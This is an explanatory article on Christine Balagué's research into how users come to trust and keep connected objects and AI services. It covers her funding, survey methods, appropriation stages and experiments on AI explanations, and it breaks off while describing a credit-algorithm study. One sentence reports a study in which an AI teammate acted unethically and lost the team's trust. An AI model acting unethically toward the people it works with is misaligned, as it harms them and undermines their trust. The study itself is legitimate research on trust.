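# Christine Balagué on trust in AI systems and how users perceive them

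## Who Christine Balagué is and how she studies users

Christine Balagué is a French management scholar and a professor at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School. She studies how people take up AI services and connected objects, which are physical products, such as watches or glucose meters, that collect data and exchange it over a network. She argues that people accept technology more readily when it is responsible. Makers of responsible AI design and govern it to limit harms such as bias, opacity and misuse of data. Transparency and explainability matter most in her account. Transparency is openness about what data a system uses, how it works and what it is for. Explainability is a system's ability to give understandable reasons for a particular output.

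Balagué's argument is partly moral and partly commercial. Researchers can check the commercial part, that responsible products win more users, because it is a claim about how people behave. Much of her evidence on users comes from surveys, so its reliability depends a good deal on what those surveys measure and who had an interest in the answer.

### From econometrics to responsible AI

Balagué trained in statistics and marketing before she studied technology users. According to her online CV, *Christine Balague*, she earned a master's in management at ESSEC in 1987, a master's in econometrics and statistics at ENSAE in 1993, and a research degree in marketing and strategy at Paris-Dauphine in 2000. She completed her doctorate in management at HEC Paris in 2005, and it won the HEC Foundation's thesis prize the following year. She obtained the habilitation, the French qualification for supervising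 doctorates, in 2013 and has been a professor at the business school since 2014.

Since 2013 she has organised her research around three chairs. A chair here is a research programme that lasts a few years, often with company funding, rather than a permanent post.

| Chair | Years | Subject | Companies named as funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Networks | 2013–2015 | How information spreads on social networks; what motivates their users | None |
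| Social Networks and IoT (connected objects) | 2016–2019 | How consumers and patients behave with connected objects and on social networks | Huawei (one year), Seb, Medtronic |
| Good in Tech | From 2019 | Responsible AI and responsible digital innovation | AG2R La Mondiale, Afnor, CGI, Danone, Fabernovel, Sycomore |

The first chair had a budget of €900,000 and the second €580,000. Good in Tech opened on 12 September 2019, according to the launch notice from IMT, the group of engineering and management schools that includes Balagué's. She directed it with Marie-Laure Salles-Djelic, then dean of the School of Management and Innovation at Sciences Po, the Paris social science university. They set out to develop measures of responsible innovation for companies, find ways to make technology responsible from the design stage, study how companies and states should govern it, and imagine what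 kind of digital society people might want.

Balagué was interested in ethics before the Good in Tech chair began. In June 2017 she spoke about the effects of algorithms on users at a study day whose French title translates as "An ethics of algorithms: a moral requirement and a competitive advantage". The chair later made the same link between ethics and competitive advantage.

### Why the funders matter

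Huawei sells phones and smartwatches, Medtronic sells insulin pumps and glucose sensors, and Seb sells kitchen appliances. All three stood to gain from knowing what keeps customers using a connected product. The Good in Tech sponsors are an insurer, a standards body, an IT services company, a food company, a digital consultancy and an asset manager. Some would profit directly from a market for responsible technology, since Afnor sells certification, and CGI and Fabernovel sell advice.

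The companies supplied money, and Balagué said in a 2019 interview, I'MTech's *Good in Tech*, that they also opened their data to the researchers and provided use cases. They have also taken part in the Good in Tech chair's events. A webinar on ChatGPT that she moderated had speakers from CGI and from Artefact, a data consultancy that later became a partner, according to *Les webinaires mensuels de la Chaire Good in Tech*, a page from her laboratory, LITEM.

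None of this is evidence that a sponsor altered a result. Company chairs are common in French business schools, and French government programmes also paid for several collaborative projects Balagué managed, though Seb led one of them, a 20-partner project on food and health. The worry is more about which questions researchers ask. The chair's programme, as described in Institut Louis Bachelier's *Good In Tech*, starts from the idea that users accept responsible technologies more readily and that these technologies therefore make markets grow. Researchers who start from that idea, with support from firms that would like it to be true, have little reason to look for irresponsible products that sell well. So her claims about how responsibility affects business need independent support more than, say, her descriptions of how people get used to a watch.

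### Public roles and present posts

Balagué has also served on French public bodies. She was vice-president of the National Digital Council, which advises the government on digital policy, from 2013 to 2016. From 2015 to 2018 she sat on Cerna, an ethics committee for digital research. The ministère des Armées, in its *Liste des membres du Comité d'éthique de la défense*, names her as a member of the Defence Ethics Committee since 2020.

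She also belonged to a commission of the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the French health authority, on the impact of its recommendations. HAS had created the commission because sound methods and online publication were not enough to get its guidance into professional practice. The commission, made up of professionals, service users and researchers, advised HAS to study what the recipients of its guidance need and how they perceive it, to anticipate whether they would accept it and make it their own. Balagué studies similar questions about consumers and their watches. The commission finished its work in April 2023 and HAS did not renew it, according to HAS's *Programme pour l'amélioration de l'impact des recommandations 2023-2028* (2023).

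An undated biography on Risk.net, *Christine Balagué*, gives her current title as Professor of AI and Society and still lists the HAS commission among her memberships. In 2024 she held a non-resident post at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, where she worked on misinformation. That post has also ended. Her Carnegie profile, *Christine Balagué*, describes her as a member of an expert group on online disinformation at Arcom, the French media regulator.

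Good in Tech has probably ended as a funded chair and continues as a research network under the same name. Institut Louis Bachelier dates the chair from 27 May 2019 to 31 March 2025 and lists no renewal. The chair's list of partners has shrunk to two companies, Artefact and CGI, alongside the academic institutions. Recent biographies of Balagué describe Good in Tech as a research network and her as its founder.

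### Trust, trustworthiness, adoption and appropriation

Suppose a woman buys a smartwatch that records her pulse, sleep and running routes and sends this data to the manufacturer's servers. She likes the watch but has doubts about her data going there.

*Trustworthiness* means the qualities of the watch and its maker that would justify trust, whether or not users notice them. For example, the woman's opinion doesn't affect whether the company protects her pulse data and keeps it from advertisers. *Trust* is her willingness to rely on the watch or its maker without being able to check everything they do. *Adoption* (or acceptance) is her decision to start using the watch. *Appropriation* is the later process by which she makes it her own and fits it into daily life. If she still charges it every night a year from now and plans her runs around it, she has appropriated it. If she has left it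 in a drawer for months, she adopted it without appropriating it.

A smartwatch user may wear her watch every day and still doubt the company, because she values the running statistics. Or she may leave it in a drawer because the strap itches. Whether she wears the watch is therefore weak evidence of whether she trusts the company. She might also trust the company completely while it sells her data, in which case her trust is misplaced.

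Psychologists make similar distinctions. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish between actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust as an attitude and trusting behaviour. They cite research in which people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it. In a cross-cultural preprint they also cite, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but advice from either changed their judgements to a similar degree. Everett, Claessens and colleagues also distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust. The woman with the watch, for example, may believe its pulse reading but distrust the people who store her data.

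Some philosophers object that trust makes sense only between people, and that people can only rely on a machine. The definition used here avoids most of that problem by including the provider, since a company can make promises about data and break them.

Balagué's work on connected objects is mainly about appropriation. An abstract of research by Zeling Zhong, whose doctorate she supervised, describes this as consumers bringing the object into their daily practices and continuing to produce data with it over the long term. The abstract, which appears in Institut Louis Bachelier's *BALAGUE Christine*, reads like a machine translation from French and seems to use "ownership" to mean appropriation. English readers could easily think it refers to buying the object.

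### How the surveys work

Balagué uses interviews as well as questionnaires. Her group has interviewed smartwatch owners, for instance, and has talked to 14 health professionals about a mobile app for teenagers with diabetes. But her claims about which factors are correlated rest mostly on surveys and on a statistical method called structural equation modeling. According to Institut Louis Bachelier, Good in Tech also plans to use this method to measure what affects users' trust.

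The method starts from the fact that nobody can observe trust directly. A researcher instead asks several questions on the same theme and treats the answers as imperfect signs of one underlying attitude. Respondents might say how far they agree, on a scale of one to seven, that "this company keeps its promises" or that "I feel safe letting it hold my data" (both invented here). If *T* is a person's trust, the answer to question *i* is

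*xᵢ = λᵢT + eᵢ*

where *λᵢ*, the loading, expresses how closely the question tracks trust, and *eᵢ* is everything else that affected the answer, such as an ambiguous word or a bad mood. With several questions some of these errors cancel out. Researchers usually drop a question whose loading is low.

The second step is to connect the attitudes. Here the researcher writes down a theory about which attitude leads to which, and software estimates how strong each link is. Take a theory on which people who see a company as ethical (*E*) trust it more (*T*), and people who trust it use its watch more (*U*):

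*T = aE + error*

*U = bT + cE + error*

When every variable is on a standard scale, *a* = 0.5 means that respondents who are one standard deviation higher on perceived ethics are, on average, half a standard deviation higher on trust. The indirect link from ethics to use through trust has a strength of *a × b*, which is 0.2 if *b* is 0.4. The coefficient *c* is the remaining direct link between ethics and use. Researchers call it mediation when one factor is linked to another through a third.

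Balagué's CV includes conference papers from 2019 and 2022 that use partial least squares (PLS), one of several ways to fit such models. PLS combines the answers about each attitude into a weighted score, then estimates regressions between the scores. The main alternative searches for the coefficients that best reproduce all the correlations among the answers at once. PLS is convenient for ideas with several parts, which is how Zhong and Balagué treated appropriation in a survey of 505 users of connected objects. However, it offers weaker tests of whether the theory as a whole fits the data.

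When the estimates match the predictions, the researcher learns that people's answers form the pattern the theory implies. This is worth knowing because the estimates could have been different. If *a* had been near zero, that would have counted against a theory in which perceived ethics contributes to trust.

However, the researcher chooses the direction of the arrows, which the data do not determine. If *c* is zero in the example, the correlation between ethics and use should equal the correlation between ethics and trust multiplied by the correlation between trust and use, which is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The predicted correlation is also 0.2 if both arrows are reversed, so that a year of happily wearing the watch leads the woman to trust its maker, and that trust leads her to rate the maker highly for ethics. It is 0.2 again if trust comes first and drives both of the others. The correlations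 therefore cannot show which of these accounts is right, no matter how many people fill in the questionnaire.

A single survey has other weak points. Someone who loves gadgets, or the brand, may score high on all three attitudes without any of them causing another. People who answer every question in one sitting also tend to carry a mood or a habit of agreeing from one answer to the next, which can look like a link between attitudes. Everett and colleagues add that many trust scales mix questions about trust with questions about whether the system is reliable, so a strong link between perceived trustworthiness and trust may partly reflect overlap between the questions. A survey of people who use connected objects also leaves out those who decided against buying one, such as a watch, because they worried about the data, and their answers matter most for a claim about adoption.

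To show causation, a researcher would have to run an experiment. They could give a randomly chosen half of a group of new owners a plain account of where their data goes, then count how many in each half still wear the watch after six months. Surveying the same owners several times is cheaper and can show whether trust rises before use does, but a third factor might still cause both.

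## Why people keep some connected objects and abandon others

In *Healthcare*, an article for The Conversation France, Balagué (2018) asked why some connected health objects succeed and others fail. She began with two that had just won prizes from a panel of experts: the Oura ring, which tracks sleep, and a patch that lets people with diabetes check their blood sugar without pricking a finger. In her view, most watches, bracelets and glasses had done less well. People bought them on a whim and forgot them in a drawer, while certain medical devices, such as glucose monitors, had become indispensable to patients. The ring, a prize-winning wellness product, doesn't fit this contrast very well, but the prize doesn't prove that people keep wearing it.

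### Gadgets and glucose monitors

Balagué thought manufacturers had promised too much. In *Healthcare*, the English version of her article, published by The Conversation, she cites a March 2017 OpinionWay poll in which 73% of French people thought connected objects could be useful for their health, but only 35% saw the benefit of using them to monitor it, and 11% owned a connected watch. She also lists the obstacles that two industry associations had found that year: high prices, fear that companies would use personal data without informed consent, the risk of dependence on the device, and doubts about reliability and security. She asks manufacturers for secure, reliable devices that respect privacy, but says it matters most that users see real value in them.

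Other figures support her point about the drawer, though a little less strongly than she put it. *The challenges of User Experience Design for the Internet of Things (IoT)*, a blog post from the Smart Objects and Social Networks Chair, which she then held, cites a 2014 study by the market research firm GfK. The study found that users abandoned more than a third of connected objects for good within six months, so well over half may still have been in use. *Objets connectés un service médical rendu peu convaincant*, an article in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, gives a bleaker figure. In a 2016 trial of activity bracelets, only 10% of participants were still using theirs a year after the experiment ended. However, people who join a trial may never have wanted a bracelet enough to buy one.

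People most likely keep connected medical devices because they would lose more by stopping than users of activity bracelets would. A person with diabetes has to know her blood sugar with or without a connected device, and the patch spares her the needle, whereas someone who takes off an activity bracelet loses a step count. *Chronic patients' satisfaction and priorities regarding medical care, information and services*, a French survey of an online patient community, found that participants with type 1 diabetes considered connected medical devices the most important service for improving their daily lives. Yet most participants were dissatisfied with the devices and with patient monitoring. A patient may well keep a device she is unhappy with because going without it is worse, so continued use is even weaker evidence of trust for a medical device than for a watch.

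The survey is also a useful check on Balagué's article, because Medtronic, which sells glucose sensors, helped fund her chair in those years. She doesn't mention its products in the article. The patients' answers support what she says about how much such devices matter to people with diabetes, but not what she says about how well they work.

Whether an object is a gadget also depends on who owns it. Balagué's example of a wellness service is a set of connected scales that sends weight and body fat to an app, which then recommends ways to keep them stable. A Dr Hansel, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, says connected scales have proved useful only for remotely monitoring heart failure, where sudden weight gain can be a sign of fluid retention.

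### From the shop to the wrist

Balagué's explanation is that objects end up in the drawer because many people adopt them without ever appropriating them. Her team interviewed smartwatch owners to find out how appropriation happens. In *Internet of Things devices appropriation process*, Benamar, Balagué and Zhong (2020) identified four stages, according to the abstract: symbolic appropriation, exploration, use construction and stabilisation. They link the process to how the owner interacts with the object and the kind of value she gets from it. Balagué had already described the stages in more detail in the 2018 article.

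In symbolic appropriation, the value a connected object has for a person is imagined, because they haven't used it yet. For example, someone picks up a connected watch in a shop, taps the screen and may be rather impressed.

At home she starts to explore the watch. She works out the buttons and the app, and pairs the watch with her phone so the two can exchange data. She then gets real value from it when she sees her first night of sleep on a chart.

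The watch's owner then decides to check her heart rate every day, because she wants to strengthen her heart. She'll ignore most of the many things the watch can measure. Balagué describes the value as joint, since it depends on both the watch's measurement and the owner's reason to care about it.

In the last stage she forgets she is wearing the watch. It keeps collecting data and sending it to her phone without any action from her. Her habits have changed too, and she now gets off the metro two stops early to walk. Balagué calls this value transformative and says owners also form an emotional relationship with the object at this stage.

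The runner can stop at any point. Balagué divides a connected object into the physical thing, the service in the app, its links with other devices, and the contact it allows with other people, and the runner may take to some of these parts and not others. She might love her charts but never share a step count. Manufacturers find this hard to predict. Balagué cites the American researchers Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who observed in 2015 that people did not use connected household objects as their makers had imagined.

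Interviews are a good way to find out what the stages feel like, but a poor way to learn how many owners reach each one or whether everyone goes through them in the same order. People who have worn a watch for a year may also remember their first week as more orderly than it was.

The fourth stage also makes it harder to infer trust from use. By then the watch sends data all day and its owner has stopped noticing. She relies on the company completely, but out of habit, and may never have considered whether she was willing to.

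Some people probably abandon connected objects because they bought the wrong ones. In the abstract of *Comprendre les objets connectés grand public*, Zhong and Balagué (2021) argue that the market is full of objects that look alike, and that average consumers fail to notice the differences. They propose a taxonomy that sorts objects by how much they improve the user's experience and how relevant they are to what people do with them. They intend it to guide buyers, and they also draw advice for companies from it. If they are right about the cause, clearer information about what each product is for should reduce abandonment. That would be a kind of transparency, though about the product's purpose rather than what happens to the data.

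### A survey of 505 users

Zhong, then a doctoral student in Balagué's chair, wanted to measure appropriation as well as describe it. In *Understanding Consumer Internet of Things Appropriation*, Zhong and Balague (2019) surveyed 505 users of connected objects. According to the abstract, they found that appropriation has six dimensions: knowledge, consciousness, self-adaptation, control, creation and psychological ownership. Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever paid for it. The abstract doesn't define the other five, but presumably knowledge means how well someone understands the object, control means how well they can make it do what they want, and creation means coming up with their own uses for it.

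The authors built the measure in two layers. Each dimension is an attitude that shows up in the answers to several questions, as trust did in the earlier example. Appropriation is then a weighted sum of the dimensions:

*A = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w₆D₆*

Here *D₁* is a person's score for knowledge, *D₂* is their score for consciousness, and so on. Each weight *w* is how much that dimension contributes to *A*. Statisticians call *A* a formative construct because its dimensions define it.

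Several questions about one attitude overlap, so a researcher can usually drop one without much harm. Appropriation, however, is a sum of six dimensions, and dropping one of them, such as control, changes what "appropriation" means. Researchers can use the software to find out whether a listed dimension adds little, but not whether the list is missing one. Trust is not among the six, so this result doesn't show whether it should be.

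*Exploring motivations and impacts of consumer Internet of Things appropriation*, a fuller abstract of what is evidently the same survey, reports that people appropriate an object more if they have a stronger need for a place of their own, for efficacy and effectance (to feel capable and see that their actions have effects), or for self-identity. A watch could meet the second need by showing a runner that her training has lowered her resting pulse, and the third by letting her think of herself as a runner. The translated abstract of Zhong's thesis, *Understanding the appropriation of consumer connected objects* (2019), which covers French consumers and the objects they own, reports strong correlations between these needs and appropriation. Neither abstract includes coefficients, so it is unclear how strong the correlations are.

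There is reason to expect some correlation anyway, because organisational psychologists had earlier proposed the same three needs as the roots of psychological ownership, which is one of the six parts of appropriation in this model. The needs may therefore predict mainly that part. Ruling this out would require testing how well they predict knowledge or control separately.

Zhong and Balagué also found that users who scored higher on appropriation saw more value in the object, were more satisfied with life and engaged in more "extra-role behaviours". The term usually means voluntary actions beyond buying and using a product, such as recommending it or helping other users. These behaviours also mediated the link between appropriation and perceived value. Zhong and Balagué interpret this to mean that a woman who has made the watch her own recommends it to friends or helps them set theirs up,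 and comes to value it more as a result.

The abstracts describe these links as impacts, but here too causation could run the other way, and a user may recommend the watch because she already values it. The link with satisfaction in life is the most doubtful, since contented people may rate both their lives and their watches higher.

It is also uncertain how far the pattern extends beyond France. An early profile of Zhong by the Smart Objects and Social Networks Chair, *Zeling Zhong*, describes a plan to compare consumers in China, the United States and France, but the thesis abstract mentions only French ones. She and Balagué returned to the psychological motives in a later chapter, *Understanding the Role of Consumer Psychological Motives in Smart Connected Objects Appropriation* (2023). Its abstract notes that researchers had mostly studied acceptance and had paid little attention to what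 users do afterwards. Their work addresses that gap, so their results bear on why people keep an object, and only indirectly on why they buy one.

### Patients, devices and doctors

If medical devices are the connected objects people tend to keep, people with chronic diseases should be among the keenest users. For *Digital health and management of chronic disease* (2021), Camille Vansimaeys, Benamar and Balagué surveyed 954 of them online about the internet, mobile apps and connected devices, then sorted the respondents by k-means clustering. In this method, the researcher chooses the number of groups, and the software places each person in the group whose average answers are closest to their own. It then recalculates the averages and repeats the process until nobody changes group. According to the abstract, this produced three groups.

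| Profile | Share of respondents | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperconnected | 8.9% | Regular use of the internet, apps and connected devices |
| Biconnected | 19.1% | Regular use of the internet and apps |
| Hypoconnected | 72% | Casual use of the internet only |

So only about 85 of the 954 belonged to the group that regularly used connected devices. The true share among patients may be lower still, because people who rarely go online are less likely to fill in an online questionnaire. This suggests that indispensable devices are exceptions even in medicine, since many chronic diseases have no equivalent of the glucose patch. The finding is consistent with Balagué's claim about glucose monitors, because she said that certain devices had become indispensable.

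The hyperconnected and biconnected patients felt more empowered than the hypoconnected ones, knew more about their treatment and were more committed to their doctors. The three groups did not differ in how often patients failed to follow their treatment, in their motivation to look after their health or in their confidence that they could manage it. In an earlier conference abstract on the same survey, listed by Institut Louis Bachelier, more connected patients perceived more benefit to their health from digital technology, even though most health measures were the same across groups. People can evidently find a technology useful without any sign that it has made them healthier. However, sicker patients may take up more technology, which would hide a real benefit.

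The groups did not differ in trust either, but this was trust in the doctor, which the researchers measured alongside commitment as one dimension of the patient-doctor relationship. The finding is evidence against the worry that patients who go online for health information generally trust their doctors less. It does not show that trust has no bearing on whether patients use connected devices, because a patient might trust her doctor entirely and still refuse to let a manufacturer store her glucose readings.

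Other researchers have treated trust in the device as a separate factor. *Factors Predicting Older People's Acceptance of a Personalized Health Care Service App* hypothesized that this trust would affect both people's intention to use the service and how well they expected it to perform, and that both effects would be stronger among people with chronic diseases. Adding a few questions about trust in the device to the 954-patient questionnaire could have tested something similar in France.

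### Where trust might come in

Balagué's team explains lasting use mainly by value, control and identity. People keep an object that benefits them, that they can master and that fits how they see themselves. None of the abstracts lists trust (in the technology or its maker) or privacy as a factor, though the questionnaires may have covered both.

Control is the factor most closely related to trust. Someone who can switch off her watch's location sensor has less need to trust the company with her movements. But a well-designed app could make her feel in control of the watch without giving her any control over what happens on the manufacturer's servers. A high score for control might therefore reflect good design, well-founded trust or a false sense of security.

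French researchers outside Balagué's team give more weight to worries about data. The abstract of a thesis from Toulouse, *Le consommateur connecté* (2019), identifies perceived risks and fears about the use of personal data as the main barriers to accepting and adopting connected objects. In *Do smart connected objects improve consumer well-being over time?*, Attié and Meyer-Waarden (2020) model what happens once people use such objects. They treat privacy concerns as a moderator, meaning that the link between, say, usefulness and well-being can vary in strength with how worried a person is. People may also refuse a connected object for reasons that have little to do with data. Ardelet, Veg-Sala and colleagues (2017), in *Entre crainte et désir pour les objets connectés*, cite a 2014 poll in which more than two thirds of French people thought connected objects were dispensable gadgets that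 make people more dependent on machines and more withdrawn.

The Toulouse thesis and Zhong's survey are easy to reconcile if fear about data mostly stops people from buying connected objects, since a survey of users leaves out people who never bought one. Such a survey would also miss people who bought an object and gave it up over privacy, unless it counted past users.

Adding a trust question to the survey would only partly have solved this. Suppose that among everyone who looks at a watch in a shop, trust in the maker has a correlation of 0.5 with eagerness to use the watch, and that the least trusting don't buy, so buyers vary only half as much in trust as all the shoppers. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among buyers falls to about 0.28. Trust would matter just as much to people deciding whether to buy, but it would look like a minor factor in a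 survey of owners. To measure its effect on adoption, researchers would have to question people before they buy and follow up with those who decide not to.

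## Perceived ethics, transparency and trust in AI services

*The role of consumer perceptions of the ethics of machine learning* (Balagué and Zhong, 2022) models what leads people to appropriate an AI service. Trust is central to the model, though the abstracts of Balagué's earlier research on connected objects do not mention it. Balagué and Zhong presented the work at a marketing science conference in June 2022. The paper's abstract sets out the order of the steps in the model, but it gives no coefficients to show how strongly they are linked. It also omits the sample size and does not name the services.

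### The 2022 model

The model begins with four beliefs users may have about a service: that it keeps their data private and secure, that it treats people fairly, that someone is accountable for what it does, and that it is open about how its algorithms work. Balagué and Zhong combine these beliefs into the perceived ethics of machine learning. In their model, perceived ethics and trust both lead to appropriation, which in turn leads users to see more value in the service and makes them more willing to recommend it. Balagué and Zhong measure this willingness with the net promoter score, for which companies ask customers to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a product.

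For example, the model predicts that if a runner thinks her machine-learning coaching app protects her data and is open about how it uses that data, she will trust the app more, organise her week around its training plans, value it more and tell her friends about it.

According to the abstract, perceived ethics had a positive influence on appropriation. Transparency's contribution is less clear. If Balagué and Zhong built perceived ethics as a weighted sum, as they had built appropriation, privacy could have a large weight and transparency a tiny one, and the overall result would look the same. The study therefore gives stronger support to Balagué's general claim that perceived ethics matters than to her emphasis on transparency.

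Balagué and Zhong also found that "fulfillment of contract obligations" mediates between perceived ethics and trust. They presumably measured users' belief that the provider keeps its commitments. If so, people who see a service as ethical trust it largely because they expect the provider to do what it promised.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that users who are one standard deviation higher on perceived ethics are 0.5 higher on the belief that the provider meets its obligations. Suppose also that, among users with the same view of the provider's ethics, those one standard deviation higher on this belief are 0.6 higher on trust. The indirect link between perceived ethics and trust is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the direct link is 0.10, the total is 0.40, and three quarters of it comes through this belief. If the links were causal, a company whose ethics charter raised its perceived ethics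 by one standard deviation, but convinced nobody that it kept its commitments, would gain 0.10 in trust rather than 0.40.

The finding is plausible for a service that users can't inspect. The runner can't audit the app's servers, but she can notice whether the company charged the price it quoted and deleted her old account when she asked. However, protecting customers' data is also an obligation, usually under both the terms of service and European law. A user who agrees that "this company protects my data" has therefore partly agreed that it meets its obligations, so some of the link may come from overlap between the questions.

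Other researchers have found similar patterns. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 45 studies that measured trust in AI with questionnaires. One study, of a personalised recommender system, found that trust mediated the relationship between users' satisfaction and their view of the system's fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. But satisfaction also increased trust, which improved users' view of the system's ethics, so the influence probably runs in both directions. In another study, people lost trust in an AI teammate, and in the whole team, when the AI acted unethically. This is better evidence that ethics affects trust, because the unethical conduct came first.

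### Fairness that users cannot see

People working with the AI teammate could see its misconduct, but users of a commercial service usually see only how it treats them, so they have little evidence of whether it is fair.

In 2019, Balagué and El Mehdi Rochd measured the fairness of recommendation algorithms themselves. According to abstracts listed by Institut Louis Bachelier, they compared several existing methods on a dataset from the entertainment industry, then proposed a new recommender system intended to be fairer without making its recommendations worse. The abstracts give no figures. In one of them, for a seminar the same year, they still planned to add the fairness criteria to their model.

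A researcher who wants to measure fairness must first choose a definition. Balagué lists five in *De l’éthique de l’IA à la future régulation de l’IA act*, an undated set of slides. Under statistical parity, an algorithm gives the favourable result to the same share of each group. Under equal opportunity, it gives that result to the same share of the people in each group who ought to get it.

These two definitions can conflict. For example, a streaming service might have a new film that 40% of men and 20% of women would enjoy. If it recommends the film to three quarters of the people in each group who would enjoy it, and to nobody else, it satisfies equal opportunity. But it fails statistical parity, because 30% of the men and only 15% of the women receive the recommendation. The abstracts don't say which definition Balagué and Rochd used. In her slides, Balagué lists a trade-off between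 fairness and performance among the criticisms of technical fixes for unfairness, so a system that avoided this trade-off would be a notable result.

A woman who uses the streaming service could not check whether it meets either definition. She sees only her own recommendations, not what the service offered to men or which films it never showed her. If researchers ask her in a survey whether the service is fair, she has to judge by the brand, what she has read and whether she liked the last film. Perceived ethics can therefore be high for an unfair service, or low for a fair one with a bad reputation. Researchers could find out how often this happens by using Balagué and Rochd's method to audit several services and then surveying the people who use them.

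### From transparency to explanations

Showing users more about AI services can bring their perceptions closer to the facts. In 2018, Balagué gave a talk on algorithmic transparency at a French event about what transparency and trust people should expect from AI. According to the machine-translated abstract, she argued that transparency is a major issue for the economy and society because algorithms are often opaque and can introduce bias, discrimination or unfairness. As far as the abstract shows, she did not test whether transparency increases trust.

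*How Big Data modifies tools for responsible AI?* (John Matthews, Cardon and Balagué, 2019) offers a framework for comparing ideas about how to build ethics into AI. The abstract lists opacity among the problems, along with discrimination and invasion of privacy, but does not describe the framework.

Companies may not share this concern about opacity. Balagué's slides summarise 20 interviews with designers of recruitment algorithms at start-ups and large firms. The designers talked about discrimination, data protection and biased data, but none mentioned opacity as a risk or explainability as a solution. They also disagreed about who was responsible for ethical problems. Some said the designer, some said the recruiter, and some argued that the algorithm was itself ethical. The designers would probably have mentioned explanations if these reliably won customers, but their customers are recruiters,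 not the rejected candidates who most need an explanation.

Jean-Marie John-Mathews, the first author of the 2019 paper, has tested explanations on the people who receive them in his own experiments. He was a doctoral student and coordinator of the Good in Tech chair, according to his profile at the school aivancity. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), he divided 400 adults in France into four equal groups and asked them to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a €1,500 loan.

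The control group received no explanation. Another group saw a table of how many points the algorithm gave for each answer and how many an applicant needed, which was possible because the algorithm only added up points. The other two groups dealt with a neural network, whose calculations are too complicated for such a table, so they received explanations that John-Mathews had produced after the decision. For one group he used the Shapley method, which estimates how much each piece of information counted for or against the applicant. The other group received "what if" explanations of how a different loan amount or a shorter repayment period would have changed the decision.

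He then asked people whether they knew how to change their application to get the loan, and whether they could predict the algorithm's decision on another application. After that, he tested each ability with two questions. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 to 7, and the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Explanation | Felt able to change the result | Correct answers | Felt able to predict other cases | Correct answers |
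|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| Shapley | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| What if | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

People who saw the Shapley explanation felt better able to change the result, but their answers were hardly better than those of people who saw no explanation. They knew which facts had counted against them but not what those facts would need to be. The "what if" explanation helped people change the result but made them worse at predicting other cases, perhaps because it drew their attention to only two facts. Only the points table improved ratings and test scores on both measures.

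The test probably exaggerates the gap. In the old German credit data that John-Mathews used, asking for a larger loan improved this applicant's chances, though most people would guess the opposite. The groups without good information might have done better with a more intuitive algorithm. But real algorithms can be counterintuitive too, and applicants most need an explanation when they would otherwise guess wrong.

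John-Mathews concludes that companies should use simple, transparent models where they can. He accepts that this isn't always possible, for example in image recognition. It is also hard when an algorithm draws on masses of detailed data about people's behaviour, the kind of AI he discusses in his thesis, according to Institut Louis Bachelier's *thesis defense of Jean-Marie John-Mathews*. A points table for such an algorithm would need thousands of rows, too many for anyone to read.

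### Do explanations increase trust?

In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on how much an explanation should contain. They expected short explanations to work better, because long ones might overwhelm people who know little about AI.

In the first experiment, 249 people used the website of FitAI, a fictional company selling personalised nutrition and wellness plans. They entered details about their health and fitness goals and received a recommended plan. Some, chosen at random, read a 55-word explanation that listed the main factors behind the recommendation. The others read a 120-word version that also described the calculation.

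The longer explanation worked slightly better, raising people's sense of understanding by about a quarter of a standard deviation and their sense of assurance by 0.28. Assurance here roughly means the belief that a company takes care over privacy, security and honest dealing, which resembles the 2022 model's belief that obligations are kept. People with more assurance thought the system had more integrity (a link of 0.55) and was more competent (0.61). Those who thought it more competent were more willing to accept the service (0.53).

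The longer explanation's estimated effect on acceptance through assurance and competence is 0.28 × 0.61 × 0.53, or about 0.09 of a standard deviation. Other paths add to this, but each is weaker. Only the 0.28 comes from random assignment. The other two numbers are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, so they could be too high, as in any single survey.

The second experiment involved 235 people and a car insurance recommendation from another invented company, CoverAI. The explanations were 53 or 398 words long and appeared either automatically or after a click on a button. When they appeared automatically, the average rating for understanding was 3.62 with the short version and 3.88 with the long one. With the button, the averages were 3.64 and 3.59, so the extra detail made no real difference. Nizette and colleagues had expected the button to help because it gave people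 more control. Some people may never have clicked it, in which case the length of the text could not affect them.

Every group in both experiments had some explanation, so the experiments measure what extra detail adds. It adds a little, provided that people see it.

The effect of an explanation may also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad for the user. In *Opening the Black Box* (2022), a post for the LexTech Institute, Niña Sayson described preliminary results, without sample sizes, from research with Bruno Kocher and Andrea Bonezzi. When an AI system decided on a loan, transparency made people more willing to use it if it had refused them, but not if it had accepted them. When the AI only gave advice, such as a recommended selling price, transparency made people more willing to use it if the advice had earned them money and less willing if it had lost them money. As in the experiments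 by Nizette and colleagues, adding more information brought only small gains.

Transparency can also lower trust. In one study reviewed by Aquilino and colleagues, people who received no information about an AI system's performance trusted it more than people who did, however the researchers framed the information. People may overestimate an AI system until they see its performance figures. If so, lower trust is the right response, but a company that judged transparency only by the trust it gained would count this as a failure.

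### Trust that a system has not earned

FitAI and CoverAI were invented companies with no working AI. Their websites made people wait a few seconds for a simulated analysis of their data. Longer explanations still increased assurance, although neither version of the system was more trustworthy than the other. Invented companies are normal in such experiments, and Nizette and colleagues kept the wording neutral. But a real company with a poor system could also add a few sentences of explanation and increase assurance without improving the system.

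In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), John-Mathews extended his credit experiment to 800 people and tested a more serious case, in which the explanation could hide discrimination. Half imagined being a woman whose application was refused by an algorithm that would have accepted it had she been a man. The other half faced a refusal by an algorithm that did not use gender. In each half, people received either one of the same three explanations or none.

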